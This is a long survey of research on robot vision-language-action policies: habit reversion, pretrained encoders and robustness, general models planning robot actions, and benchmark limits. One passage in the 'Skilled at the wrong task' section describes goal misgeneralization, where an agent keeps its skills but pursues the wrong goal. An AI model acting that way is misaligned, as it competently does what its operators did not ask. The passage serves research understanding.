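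### Guidance, a few extra recordings and better wording

Another way to weaken a habit is to subtract it. Fang, Feng and colleagues run a policy that sees the instruction alongside one that doesn't, and exaggerate the difference between their outputs:

guided action = without instruction + ω × (with instruction − without instruction)

Suppose the policy would move the gripper 4 cm left, towards the familiar object, without the instruction, and 1 cm left with it. With ω = 1.5, the value the team uses for π0.5, the result is 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, so the gripper moves half a centimetre to the right. On LIBERO-CF, the method raised π0.5's success on the requested task from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it performed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Each decision took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80. In trials on a physical arm, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.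 The method can't give the policy a skill it lacks.

A small amount of the right data did more. On four alternative tasks with the physical arm, where the usual task in each scene had 20 demonstrations, the team varied how many demonstrations each alternative had:

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| One | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
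| Two | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The extra recordings also taught the robot the movements, so the gain doesn't come only from following instructions better. Still, a dataset with a 20-to-2 imbalance in recordings was enough for π0.5 to do the requested task in over half the attempts. This is encouraging for anyone who can't record every task in every scene.

In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a second model that uses camera images to rewrite the instruction as the robot works. To train it, they tried 16 variants of a sequence of instructions on a frozen π0.5 policy and kept the one that worked best. In the environments where they had searched, this improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a physical arm. Instructions with nearly the same meaning could produce very different behaviour, which would be expected if π0.5 treats phrases partly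 as triggers. On some tasks no wording helped, and in unfamiliar scenes rewriting could hurt performance, so they added a predictor that decides when to keep the original instruction.

### Skilled at the wrong task

Yang and colleagues, at the Chinese carmaker Leapmotor, trained Leap-VLA mainly to let a slow VLM work with a fast action expert. It succeeded on 20.4% of LIBERO-PRO's new tasks. When asked to turn the stove off, the robot turned the burner on. When asked to put the wine bottle on the stove, it sometimes carried the bottle to the rack, where it had always gone in training. On the original bottle task, the failures they show are slipped grasps. Yang and colleagues call the reversions to trained behavior systematic, which is a strong claim to base on eight recorded failures, of which four were reversions (both failures with the stove and two of six with the bottle). LIBERO-CF's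 much larger sample also suggests that policies revert to trained behavior.

AI safety researchers study this pattern as goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known example, an agent learned to play a platform game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other. Robot training data has the same ambiguity when a scene has only one task, because following the instruction and repeating a habit produce identical recordings.

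Moving the object helps show whether a policy is replaying a movement or acting as if it had the wrong goal. The robot that closed its gripper where the salad dressing used to stand was replaying a movement. A policy that picks the wrong object and then follows it to a new place, as *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes, behaves much more as if it had the wrong goal. The second kind of failure can do more damage because the robot adapts to whatever is in its way. For example, it could light a burner by skilfully performing the old task, whereas a robot that fumbled the knob would leave the stove as it was.

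Newer policies may resist habits better, since π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on tasks that reversed what it had seen in training.

### When the right action is to do nothing

A policy trained only on successful demonstrations has no examples of when it should keep still. When Yang and colleagues gave Leap-VLA instructions that mentioned objects absent from the scene, it still handled the objects that were there, grasping an unrelated plate in one recording and knocking over a bottle in another.

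One team made counterexamples without recording new data by pairing LIBERO's existing scenes with instructions from other suites that named missing objects, and labelling no movement as the correct action. After training on 240 such episodes, the robot still moved in about 41% of the video frames when the instruction was impossible. Adding ordinary demonstrations from the same scenes raised this to 66–70%. The robot stopped moving altogether on impossible instructions only when the team also trained the VLM to write a short description of the scene and judge whether the instruction matched it. It still completed all 20 feasible attempts.

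The first version of that judge also learned a shortcut. Its training examples of impossible instructions all came from one set of scenes and its feasible ones from others, so it learned to recognize the scenes and blocked every attempt in the first set, including the feasible ones. After the team mixed both kinds of instruction in the same scenes, the judge blocked 166 of 180 impossible attempts and allowed all 20 feasible ones.

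## Does a better pretrained model make a more robust policy?

If a policy inherits its robustness from its pretrained model, a better model should make the robot cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can test this by changing only the pretrained model and keeping the robot data, training method and tests the same. The prediction mostly holds when they compare a pretrained model with no pretraining, but it is much less reliable when they compare one pretrained model with a supposedly better one.

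### Fifteen frozen image encoders

In a 2023 study, Burns and colleagues compared 15 pretrained image encoders. They froze each encoder and trained a small network on its features to imitate ten demonstrations of a task. The ten simulated tasks included opening a microwave, turning a knob and hammering a nail. They then tested the policies, without further training, under new lighting, with new textures, and with one, three or nine distracting objects in view.

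Four of the 15 encoders had learned from videos of people handling objects, which many roboticists expected to produce the best encoders. Two of the four, R3M and VIP, beat the standard encoders in the training scenes, but under the shifts the best of the four came only seventh. A small version of MVP, another of the four, fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. Several encoders trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, held up better. More data didn't guarantee robustness either. A small version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, did worse than its predecessor DINO in both the training and the changed scenes.

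The team also looked for a property that would identify the robust encoders in advance. Among vision transformers, neither accuracy on ImageNet nor a preference for shape over texture predicted success under shift. The best predictor was how closely an encoder's attention follows the outlines of objects. The team measured this with the Jaccard index:

*J* = area that is both attended and part of the object / area that is either

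If the attention covers 60 of a mug's 100 pixels and 20 pixels of the table, *J* is 60/120, or 0.5. When an encoder has a high *J*, the mug features it passes to the policy probably change little when the table changes.

In a small physical test, the robot had to pick up a screwdriver that lay in a new place under different light. It succeeded in four of ten attempts with MoCo-v3, an encoder with a high index, and in none with MVP. With MVP, the robot failed to locate the screwdriver. With MoCo-v3, it usually found the screwdriver but often gripped it badly, so most of those failures look like execution failures. Ten attempts are too few to be conclusive.

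### No encoder is best everywhere

Later work casts doubt on segmentation as a general guide. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, trained policies on nine pretrained encoders in four simulated settings. Encoders trained on ImageNet did well in MetaWorld, which has cartoonish images. DINO and DINOv2 did well in the realistic kitchens of RoboCasa, and R3M did well in SimplerEnv. The table gives the correlation between three properties of an encoder and the success of the policies built on it:

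| Property of the encoder | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 |
| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| Recovering the simulator's state | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

For the last row, the team trained a single linear layer on each encoder's features to recover the simulator's record of the scene, such as each object's position, orientation and shape, and the robot's joint angles. With nine encoders, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.67 in either direction, so only the last row stands out clearly. The same score, computed in simulation, also tracked success on a physical arm for five of the encoders.

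These correlations are with overall success, not robustness. Segmentation predicted success best in RoboCasa, where the test scenes differ markedly from the training scenes, so the result doesn't contradict Burns and colleagues outright. But the best predictor changes from one simulator to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that some encoders are better for robots in general.

How a policy uses an encoder also matters. In *Patch Policy* (2026), where the policy takes its visual input from frozen encoders, the ranking of encoders for a given task stayed much the same across policy architectures, and SigLIP 2 fell short in every environment. The paper suggests that SigLIP 2 loses geometric detail that a robot needs because it learns to match images with captions. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trains a policy to predict an encoder's features for future images. With this method, SigLIP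 2 had the highest average on LIBERO-Plus, 76.2%, compared with 74.9% for DINOv2 and 60.0% for a code designed only to reconstruct images, though no encoder was best under every kind of shift.

### Nine VLMs in the same policy

Whole VLMs are harder to compare, because the builders of VLAs usually change much else along with the backbone. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) held the rest fixed. It gave each VLM a learned token and a small network that turns the features at that token into movements, which together make up less than 1% of the parameters. The policy receives a single camera image and the instruction, but not the robot's joint positions, so it has to rely on the VLM.

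The team trained nine VLMs this way and tested them in three simulations. In Calvin, the robot trains in three scenes and works in a fourth with different colours, and the score is the average number of tasks it completes in a row, out of five. The other two were SimplerEnv's four WidowX tasks and LIBERO's ten long tasks. Six of the nine VLMs give a fair picture:

| VLM | Parameters | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO |
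|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, smallest | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, third of four sizes | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, largest | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, larger | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. The team then correlated these results with each VLM's general ability, estimated from its scores on standard tests such as answering questions about images. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. With nine models, the two negative figures are indistinguishable from zero, so a more capable VLM neither reliably helped nor hurt on those two benchmarks.

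The Calvin results give some support to the idea of inherited robustness, because Calvin tests policies in an unseen scene and general ability mattered there. However, SimplerEnv also involves a shift, since the policies learn from real images and work in simulated ones. The Calvin correlation also comes mostly from the gap between the Qwen models and the other three, and among the four sizes of Qwen3-VL, the smallest did best. The ability scores for PaliGemma and Kosmos are rough, because the team took them from a narrower set of tests and then marked them down.

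Having a pretrained VLM at all made a large difference. When three of the models started from random weights instead, their Calvin scores fell from 3.5–4.1 to 1.1–1.8, and their SimplerEnv scores fell from 47–55% to 15–18%. As with RT-2, the size of these networks probably makes the benefit look larger than it is.

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven versions of a common remedy, which is to train the VLM on questions about robots and spatial relationships before turning it into a policy. Practice at pointing to locations improved a Qwen model's pointing by about 20%, and questions drawn from real robot recordings improved its score on such questions by 60%. On Calvin, though, all seven versions did slightly worse than the unmodified VLMs, by at most 0.18 of a task.

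### The vision encoder as the bottleneck

To find out which part of the VLM limits the policy, the team froze one part at a time. Freezing the word embeddings, which turn the instruction's words into numbers, had little effect. Freezing the vision encoder cut the Calvin score of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL from 3.86 to 2.86 and that of PaliGemma from 3.51 to 0.50. The larger Qwen2.5-VL with a frozen vision encoder still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters but did worse than the smaller one trained in full, so the number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the drop.

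One possible reason is that simulated images look different from photographs. To test this, the team first trained a Qwen3-VL model with 4.4 billion parameters to predict robot actions, written as FAST tokens, from the real images in BridgeData V2. They then froze its vision encoder and trained the policy as before. The success rate on SimplerEnv was 45.7%, compared with 27.6% without the extra training. It was 28.0% when the vision encoder was also frozen during the extra training.

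The team concludes that the features a VLM learns for answering questions lack the fine detail that control needs, even on real images. Because the extra step used the same recordings as the policy's own training, it shows that the vision encoder has to learn from robot data at some stage, but not that a better encoder could be prepared in advance. When the encoder was also updated during policy training, the extra step added only about three points, from 56.3% to 59.4%.

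These tests were all in simulation, but a comparison on physical robots gave a similar result. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) puts three VLMs into the same policy design and reports that a larger backbone did not give uniformly better results. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, while only PaliGemma 2 had any success at folding shirts.

### Severe shifts favour pretrained encoders

Ranking pretrained models doesn't show how much pretraining helps when conditions change a lot. A hard test case is model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how the scene and its reward will change after each action, and practises inside those predictions. An earlier study found that pretrained encoders did not help these agents learn faster and made them generalize worse. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*,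 Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) suspected that the earlier study's shifts were too mild, because the agents had met the same types of change in training.

In one study, researchers replaced the image encoder of DreamerV3, a widely used agent, with DINOv2 or CLIP. They froze the pretrained weights in some versions, trained only the last quarter of the layers in others, and trained all the layers in the rest. They tested the agents on picking up objects with a simulated arm and driving a simulated car on a highway.

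With unseen objects in new positions, the encoder trained from scratch still did best, as in the earlier study. The results reversed when the table also changed from light to dark wood. The agent trained from scratch did worse than one acting at random, and its wrist camera tended to turn away from the table. DINOv2 with only its last layers trained lost 28% of its return, the smallest loss of any agent. On the highway, the agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its return in moderately bad weather and 87% in fog and darkness, while frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%.

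When the whole pretrained encoder was trained, the agents scored well in familiar conditions, but under the hardest shifts they were almost as fragile as the agent trained from scratch. Their encoders had also lost most of their ability to classify ImageNet photographs, a sign of the erosion described earlier. Across the encoders, ImageNet accuracy after training correlated with return, at 0.92 in the worst weather and 0.86 on the dark table. Burns and colleagues found no such link, but all their encoders were frozen, whereas here accuracy mostly reflects how much each encoder forgot. The study covers only two pretrained encoders, with three training runs per version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

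This is in tension with VLM4VLA, where freezing the vision encoder greatly reduced performance. Part of the explanation may be that the two studies test different abilities. A frozen encoder can help an agent cope with a change in the weather and still lack the detail needed to place a carrot. Training only some of the layers is a compromise between robustness and detail.

### Effective robustness in five repainted houses

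In *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*, Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020) made an early case for pretrained features in both navigation and manipulation. They trained navigation policies in one simulated building and ran them on a physical robot in different real buildings. In manipulation, they report that a policy trained on raw pixels succeeded every time in its training scenes but only 4% of the time with new textures. Policies that used features pretrained on tasks such as depth estimation were close to perfect both in the training scenes and with new textures.

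Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, report results that can be used to estimate effective robustness. They trained simulated agents to find a bed, a fridge or a television in five houses. They then changed the surfaces, the lighting, the sky and the appearance of the objects, and added clutter, but kept the floor plan and object positions, so the correct route stayed the same. Four of the eight types of agent learned vision from scratch, and the other four used a frozen encoder.

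Measuring effective robustness requires a baseline curve β, and the obvious choice is a line through the four agents trained from scratch. On the logit scale, that line has a slope of about −0.04, so success in the original house predicts almost nothing about success in the changed one. This is largely because five of DreamerV3's 25 training runs never learned the original house, so it averaged only 76% there and 62% after the changes. A policy with a low starting score has less room to fall, and *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) reports the same effect in manipulation policies tested before and after a scene changes.

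A cruder method works without a line. Two learning methods, PPO and the model-based TD-MPC2, appear both with and without a frozen encoder, and the paired agents did about equally well in the original house (93% for PPO from scratch and 99% for TD-MPC2 from scratch). The agent trained from scratch can then stand in for β:

| Agent | Original house | Changed house | Same method from scratch, changed house | Estimated effective robustness |
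|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with MAE | 92% | 26% | 29% | −3 points |
| PPO with I-JEPA | 90% | 39% | 29% | +10 points |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 92% | 66% | 29% | +37 points |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 99% | 80% | 54% | +26 points |

DINOv2 brought a large gain with both learning methods. MAE brought none, although it is also a large pretrained network and has the same architecture as I-JEPA. Pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and the kind of pretraining matters a lot. It is unclear why DINOv2 did best, because it is larger than the other two and was trained on more images with a different method.

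The estimated gains depend on the baseline, and PPO from scratch is unusually fragile. When the team replaced only the model of the target object, which barely altered the image, PPO's success rate fell from 94% to 58%. In the changed house, PPO with DINOv2 gains 37 points over PPO from scratch but only 12 over TD-MPC2 from scratch, which reached 54%. I-JEPA's ten-point gain is even less reliable. In a separate run that the team broke down by house, I-JEPA beat plain PPO by 44 points in one house and roughly matched or trailed it in the other four.

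Despite these gains, the agents were quite fragile. Repainting the walls, floors and ceilings hurt most agents more than any other single change, and in the hardest house even TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 found its target only half the time. Each house had one target in a fixed place, so the agents may have learned to navigate by the wallpaper, in which case repainting removed landmarks as well as changing the scene's look.

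### The same encoder with a different connection

A policy's robustness can change greatly while its pretrained encoder stays the same. Many policies receive a single summary of each image from the encoder. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) replaced this summary with a small trainable layer that weighs the features of each image patch, so the policy can learn which patches matter for the task. They kept the encoder frozen in both versions.

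On a physical arm, the robot had to pick up a small box and put it in a tin. Both versions used DINOv3, and the team scored 20 attempts per condition, with half credit for a successful pick-up:

| Connection to the encoder | Familiar scene | With distracting objects |
|---|---|---|
| One summary per image | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Trainable weighting of patches | 85.0% | 75.0% |

The two policies score nearly the same in the familiar scene, so the second has an effective robustness of at least 57.5 points relative to the first, and pretraining can't explain any of it. The first policy failed when a single distracting object appeared, despite its recent, powerful encoder. The team repeated the comparison in simulation with 14 encoders. Average success in familiar scenes rose only from 63.1% to 66.4%, but success under new lighting and tabletops tripled for several encoders. CLIP and an encoder trained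 on labelled photographs did not benefit. The share of attention on the robot and the relevant objects correlated at 0.81 with success under shift. Burns and colleagues had found a similar correlation for segmentation, but here a trained layer can improve the share of attention.

The pretrained features still have to be good. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that a planning method built directly on DINOv2 features breaks down when the background changes or distractors appear. Adding a small encoder that learns to keep only what matters for control removed the drop in performance. When the same method used an image encoder trained from scratch, performance dropped 29.4% on average.

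### The numbers missing for VLAs

There is no equivalent yet of the navigation estimate for the VLMs in VLM4VLA. Zhang and colleagues report Calvin scores in the unseen scene but not in the three training scenes. They also did not test on a physical WidowX arm, which would be the familiar condition for SimplerEnv. A Qwen model's higher score on Calvin could therefore come from greater robustness or from a policy that is better in every scene. Burns and colleagues tested their encoders in both familiar and changed scenes, but they did not train an encoder from scratch as a baseline.

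Filling the gap for Calvin would require each VLM's score in the training scenes and a set of policies without VLM pretraining to fit the line to. Those policies would need to cover a wide range of success in the training scenes, and could perhaps be small networks saved at different stages of training. The baselines trained from random weights aren't enough by themselves, because they may be as far behind in the training scenes as in the new one.

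## Is a learned action policy needed if a general model plans?

The VLMs in those comparisons all had to learn to output movements, and during that training a policy can lose web knowledge or memorize a path. Some roboticists now skip this step and use a general model without further training. The model decides what the robot should do next, and separate software controls the movement. The idea dates to at least 2022, when Google researchers published SayCan, in which a language model chose among trained skills according to what was possible in the scene.

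Interest grew after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some brushes. Over five iterations, the model painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Fixed skills in an unfamiliar kitchen

Many humanoid robots have three layers of control. A VLM interprets the request, a VLA turns it into commands, and a whole-body controller coordinates the joints. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, asked whether the middle layer is still necessary. They removed the VLA and had Astra call ready-made motor skills on a Unitree G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The system works as follows:

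1. The robot explores the kitchen. Astra chooses where it should walk, and the system records wide-angle phone video, depth images, laser scans and the robot's joint positions.
2. From these recordings, Astra builds a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in a simulator. The copy and the stored images serve as a memory of things the camera can no longer see.
3. A person makes a request, and Astra splits it into steps.
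4. For each step, Astra picks a skill and a target. The skills are walking to a place, picking up, putting down, opening a drawer and taking something out of a drawer.
5. The skill's own software works out the movement. To pick up a carton, it computes a grip, plans the arm's path and drives the motors.
6. The skill corrects small errors by itself, trying again if necessary, and returns the outcome to Astra, which then chooses the next step.

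Many VLAs fail when objects are moved. HomeBody is less affected because each skill takes the target's position as an input, so moving a carton changes only the position passed to the skill.

Huh and colleagues show videos of a robot doing two household tasks. In one, it gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away spoiled cartons. In the other, a person asks for some forgotten medicine without saying where it is. The robot finds the right drawer from its stored images, opens it with its right hand, delivers the medicine and discards a carton with its left. They don't report the number of attempts or a success rate for these demonstrations. The system had no training data from this kitchen, but the robot toured it before starting work and would have to do the same in any other home.

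The videos are also sped up, by up to 14 times in one drawer clip. According to 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), the team acknowledges that the robot pauses between skills while Astra computes. The report also notes that the skill library is still small and that the robot never rummages for things, as people do when they tidy.

Long chores need very reliable skills. Suppose tidying a kitchen takes 12 skill calls and each succeeds 90% of the time. If any failure ends the chore, the robot completes it about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If the planner notices each failure and repeats the skill once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chore 89%, assuming that a failed grasp leaves the object within reach. Han Zheng, a co-founder of the robotics company 苏度科技, expects general models to plan and trained models to grasp and insert, but he thinks good planning is wasted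 if the skills work only some of the time (母, 2026, *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*).

A fixed set of skills can also limit a capable model. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had Astra control a two-armed robot in two ways. When it chose predefined motions from text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler test. When it worked from camera images and produced the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test of choosing objects, where conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time. Because the two approaches faced different tests, and text descriptions may be a poor guide to which motion fits a scene, these results don't show that skill libraries are a bad approach in general.

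### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

In HomeBody, engineers supply the skills, whereas the models in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) write their own. Each general model ran as a coding agent, which can write and run code, and controlled a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes in different scenes, during which it could save files such as notes, code and skills. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. It started each new scene with a copy of those files and nothing else from practice or earlier test scenes.

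The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a November update of Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores for playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. These four tasks account for about 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only about a third of the episodes in the other six tasks.

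All the models failed at two household chores. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Both chores require an awkward grasp, on a thin rim or loose cloth, and then placement in a confined space. It is unclear from the success counts which step caused the failures. Figure's towel-folding results came from a different robot and chore, but they show that a policy trained on enough examples can handle cloth.

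These results are good evidence that a general model can make sensible choices for a robot without being fine-tuned on robot actions. The abacus sums and melodies changed from scene to scene, and RoboSemanticBench found that fine-tuned VLAs usually grasp the wrong block when the right one depends on arithmetic. The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because each model had practised the same kind of task five times. Outsiders can't inspect the models' training data, so "no action training" means only that the testers did none.

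### Correcting a learned policy

The alternative to removing the VLA is to let a general model supervise it. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, compared the two on simulated robots. In the combined system, π0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 steps. Astra looks at the scene and either executes the first few steps or replaces them with a short correction of its own. Each of the three tests had ten tasks with five attempts per task:

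| Test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (two arms, including folding and building) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| RoboLab (one arm, mostly pick and place) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Many-fingered hands (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

(The RoboDojo figure for π0.5 alone comes from published results, which the team reweighted to match its own selection of tasks.)

The training of π0.5 explains much of the difference. For RoboDojo and the many-fingered hands, it was trained on demonstrations of the test tasks, and Astra did better with it than alone. RoboLab had no such demonstrations, so the team used a version trained on the DROID recordings, and Astra did better without it. The Galbot Team suggests that Astra sometimes spent its effort correcting proposals that suited the task badly. In these tests, the learned policy contributed skill at movements it had been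 trained on, while the general model provided most of the ability to handle other tasks. The team also picked six of the ten RoboDojo tasks from those on which π0.5 had done worst, which left Astra plenty of room to help.

Individual RoboDojo tasks divide the same way. Astra alone scored higher than the combination at sorting objects into classes (100 versus 71 out of 100) but lower at building a tower (12 versus 64). In the combined system, π0.5 performed about 86% of the steps on RoboDojo and 88% with the many-fingered hands. Astra mostly took over after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a failed placement. It was sometimes wrong about whether a task was finished, and once marked a task complete while an egg that should have stood upright lay on its side.

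In another test mentioned in 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), Astra reviewed a VLA's proposed actions, which raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining. The robot still failed about three times out of four.

How much a supervisor can fix depends on what it is allowed to change. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), Astra can move the gripper itself or call a frozen policy for up to 300 physics steps at a time, but the policy always receives the original instruction. Astra can therefore stop a policy that is going for the wrong object, but it can't tell the policy to go for a different one. A person coaching π0.7 can.

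Physical Intelligence thinks that no amount of good instruction can replace learned physical skill. It compares this to learning the violin, where a teacher's explanations give the student little more than a starting point. Results with many-fingered hands support this. When Astra set the finger targets itself, it sometimes closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away, or lifted with two fingers too weakly to hold it.

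### Precision, touch and speed

Without a learned policy, a general model succeeds much less often when a task needs an exact fit. In tests described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, studied the same weakness in more than 2,000 trials. They gave Astra simple tools for looking at the scene, shifting and rotating the gripper, and checking whether the task was complete. Astra used depth information, learned simple strategies from demonstrations in its prompt, and corrected its grip from touch readings, so it does not depend on verbal instruction alone. On RoboDojo it succeeded 26.92% of the time, close to the Galbot Team's figure. The researchers also built tasks that are easy to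 understand but need exact angles and a combined shift and rotation, and Astra succeeded in 11.1% of them. On physical robots it managed simple pick-and-place reliably but averaged 40% success overall, and it failed some of the constrained tasks every time.

This is the same gap between understanding and execution that VLAs show, but here the model wasn't trained on a narrow set of movements. Narrow robot data therefore can't fully explain poor precision. A model that has never had to act on its estimates of where objects are may be imprecise for other reasons. It is also harder to check reliably whether a task is complete in a real kitchen than in a simulator.

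Speed is a separate limit. In the Galbot Team's locomotion test, each call to Astra took about 40 seconds, far longer than a VLA needs to choose its next movements. Thirty seconds of walking required 250 calls, or roughly 2.8 hours of computing, during which the simulated physics was paused. None of Astra's five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal, even though it only had to describe the motion and a pretrained controller moved the joints. 机器之心 reports that when someone let Astra steer a four-legged robot that needed 50 commands per second, it ran for only five seconds.

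HomeBody can tolerate Astra's slow thinking because it calls Astra only between skills, when a delay does little harm to a task such as picking up a carton from a counter. Keeping a robot upright requires a faster controller, because the robot could fall before Astra responds. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. It concluded that the models available at the time couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

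Even when a robot can safely wait for a general model, using one can be slow and expensive. 数智前线 describes a trial in which Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder, and mentions a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part. Toropov's shorter episodes cost about $5 each. A small trained policy on the robot would do the same work much faster, so developers may want one even for movements that a general model can already make.

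The limits are changing quickly, and most of these measurements come from the first version of GPT-6 Astra. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on 16 tasks with physical two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading system's odds on Playground's relative scale then rose 21-fold within three months. Some of the founders 母 quotes think companies building specialized robot models have only a year or two to prove themselves. Others point out that a general model's developer would still have to collect physical data and solve problems with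 hardware, delay and cost.

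## What current tests can and cannot show

The success rates in these disputes come from simulators, laboratories and unfamiliar homes, and some are much weaker evidence of generalization than others. A test cannot distinguish between policies if it is so easy that they all pass, or so unlike a real robot's surroundings that they all fail.

### Scores at the ceiling

Recent policies succeed in more than 98% of attempts on the original LIBERO (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *MESA*). In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues tested how well LIBERO scores predict performance on a physical robot. They fine-tuned five VLAs on 90 LIBERO tasks and ran 4,500 simulated attempts with each. Nearly all the models scored between 90% and 95%. When the same five models were trained on DROID data and controlled a real Franka arm in six scenes, their performance ranged from poor to good.

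A policy can even do well on LIBERO without web pretraining. Wilcox and colleagues trained a diffusion policy from scratch that reached 90.7% on the 90 tasks. On their own single-arm benchmark, where the objects and their positions change in every attempt, the same method averaged 1.1%. It could learn to put a lime in a bowl from 1,000 demonstrations of that task alone, but its success fell to zero when it was trained on other tasks as well.

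A ceiling also makes effective robustness impossible to measure. Fitting the baseline curve β requires policies with a wide range of scores in familiar conditions, so it can't be done if they all score about 95%. Altered versions of LIBERO can have the opposite problem. Wilcox and colleagues argue that all current models score near zero on them, so these tests can't rank the models either. π0 does score near zero on LIBERO-PRO's hardest tests, but policies trained with some newer methods succeed in more than a quarter of attempts.

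### What counts as unseen

When Ai and colleagues announced π0.7, they wrote that it could perform tasks "never seen in its training data". In their paper, they say more cautiously that it is hard to determine which tasks are truly unseen with such a large and varied dataset. They had not deliberately collected data for the new tasks, but a related skill could appear under another label or as an incidental part of another chore. For example, a search for "air fryer" would miss a recording of someone opening a similar drawer.

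The Decoder compares this to data contamination in language models, where test questions turn up in the training data. Ai and colleagues reply that recombining familiar pieces is the essence of compositional generalization, and that the practical benefit is much the same either way. That is reasonable for someone who only needs the robot to do the task, but it doesn't settle where the ability came from. If the robot data already contained most of the skill, web pretraining may have contributed little.

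"Unseen" also means different things in different experiments. In INT-ACT, an unseen object is one that is absent from a particular public dataset. For DreamZero, the combination of movement and object type is absent, and for Figure's humanoid, the homes and the items in them are unseen. Different groups' scores on unseen tasks are therefore not comparable.

### How closely simulation tracks reality

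A simulator can repeat a scene exactly and change one thing in it, which is very hard to do in a real kitchen. But it is difficult to know whether a failure in simulation would also happen on a real robot. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *REALM* by simulating the robot used to collect the DROID dataset, so that policies trained on those real recordings could run without any simulated training data. They replayed real movements in the simulator and tuned 14 friction and inertia settings until the simulated joints followed the real ones closely.

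REALM varies 15 factors, 14 from the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues plus lighting. Attempts earn partial credit. For example, putting an object in a container has five stages worth equal credit: reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, bringing it close to the container and getting it inside. To validate the simulator, the team ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts with three VLAs, seven tasks and five of the factors. Real and simulated scores correlated strongly (p < 0.001).

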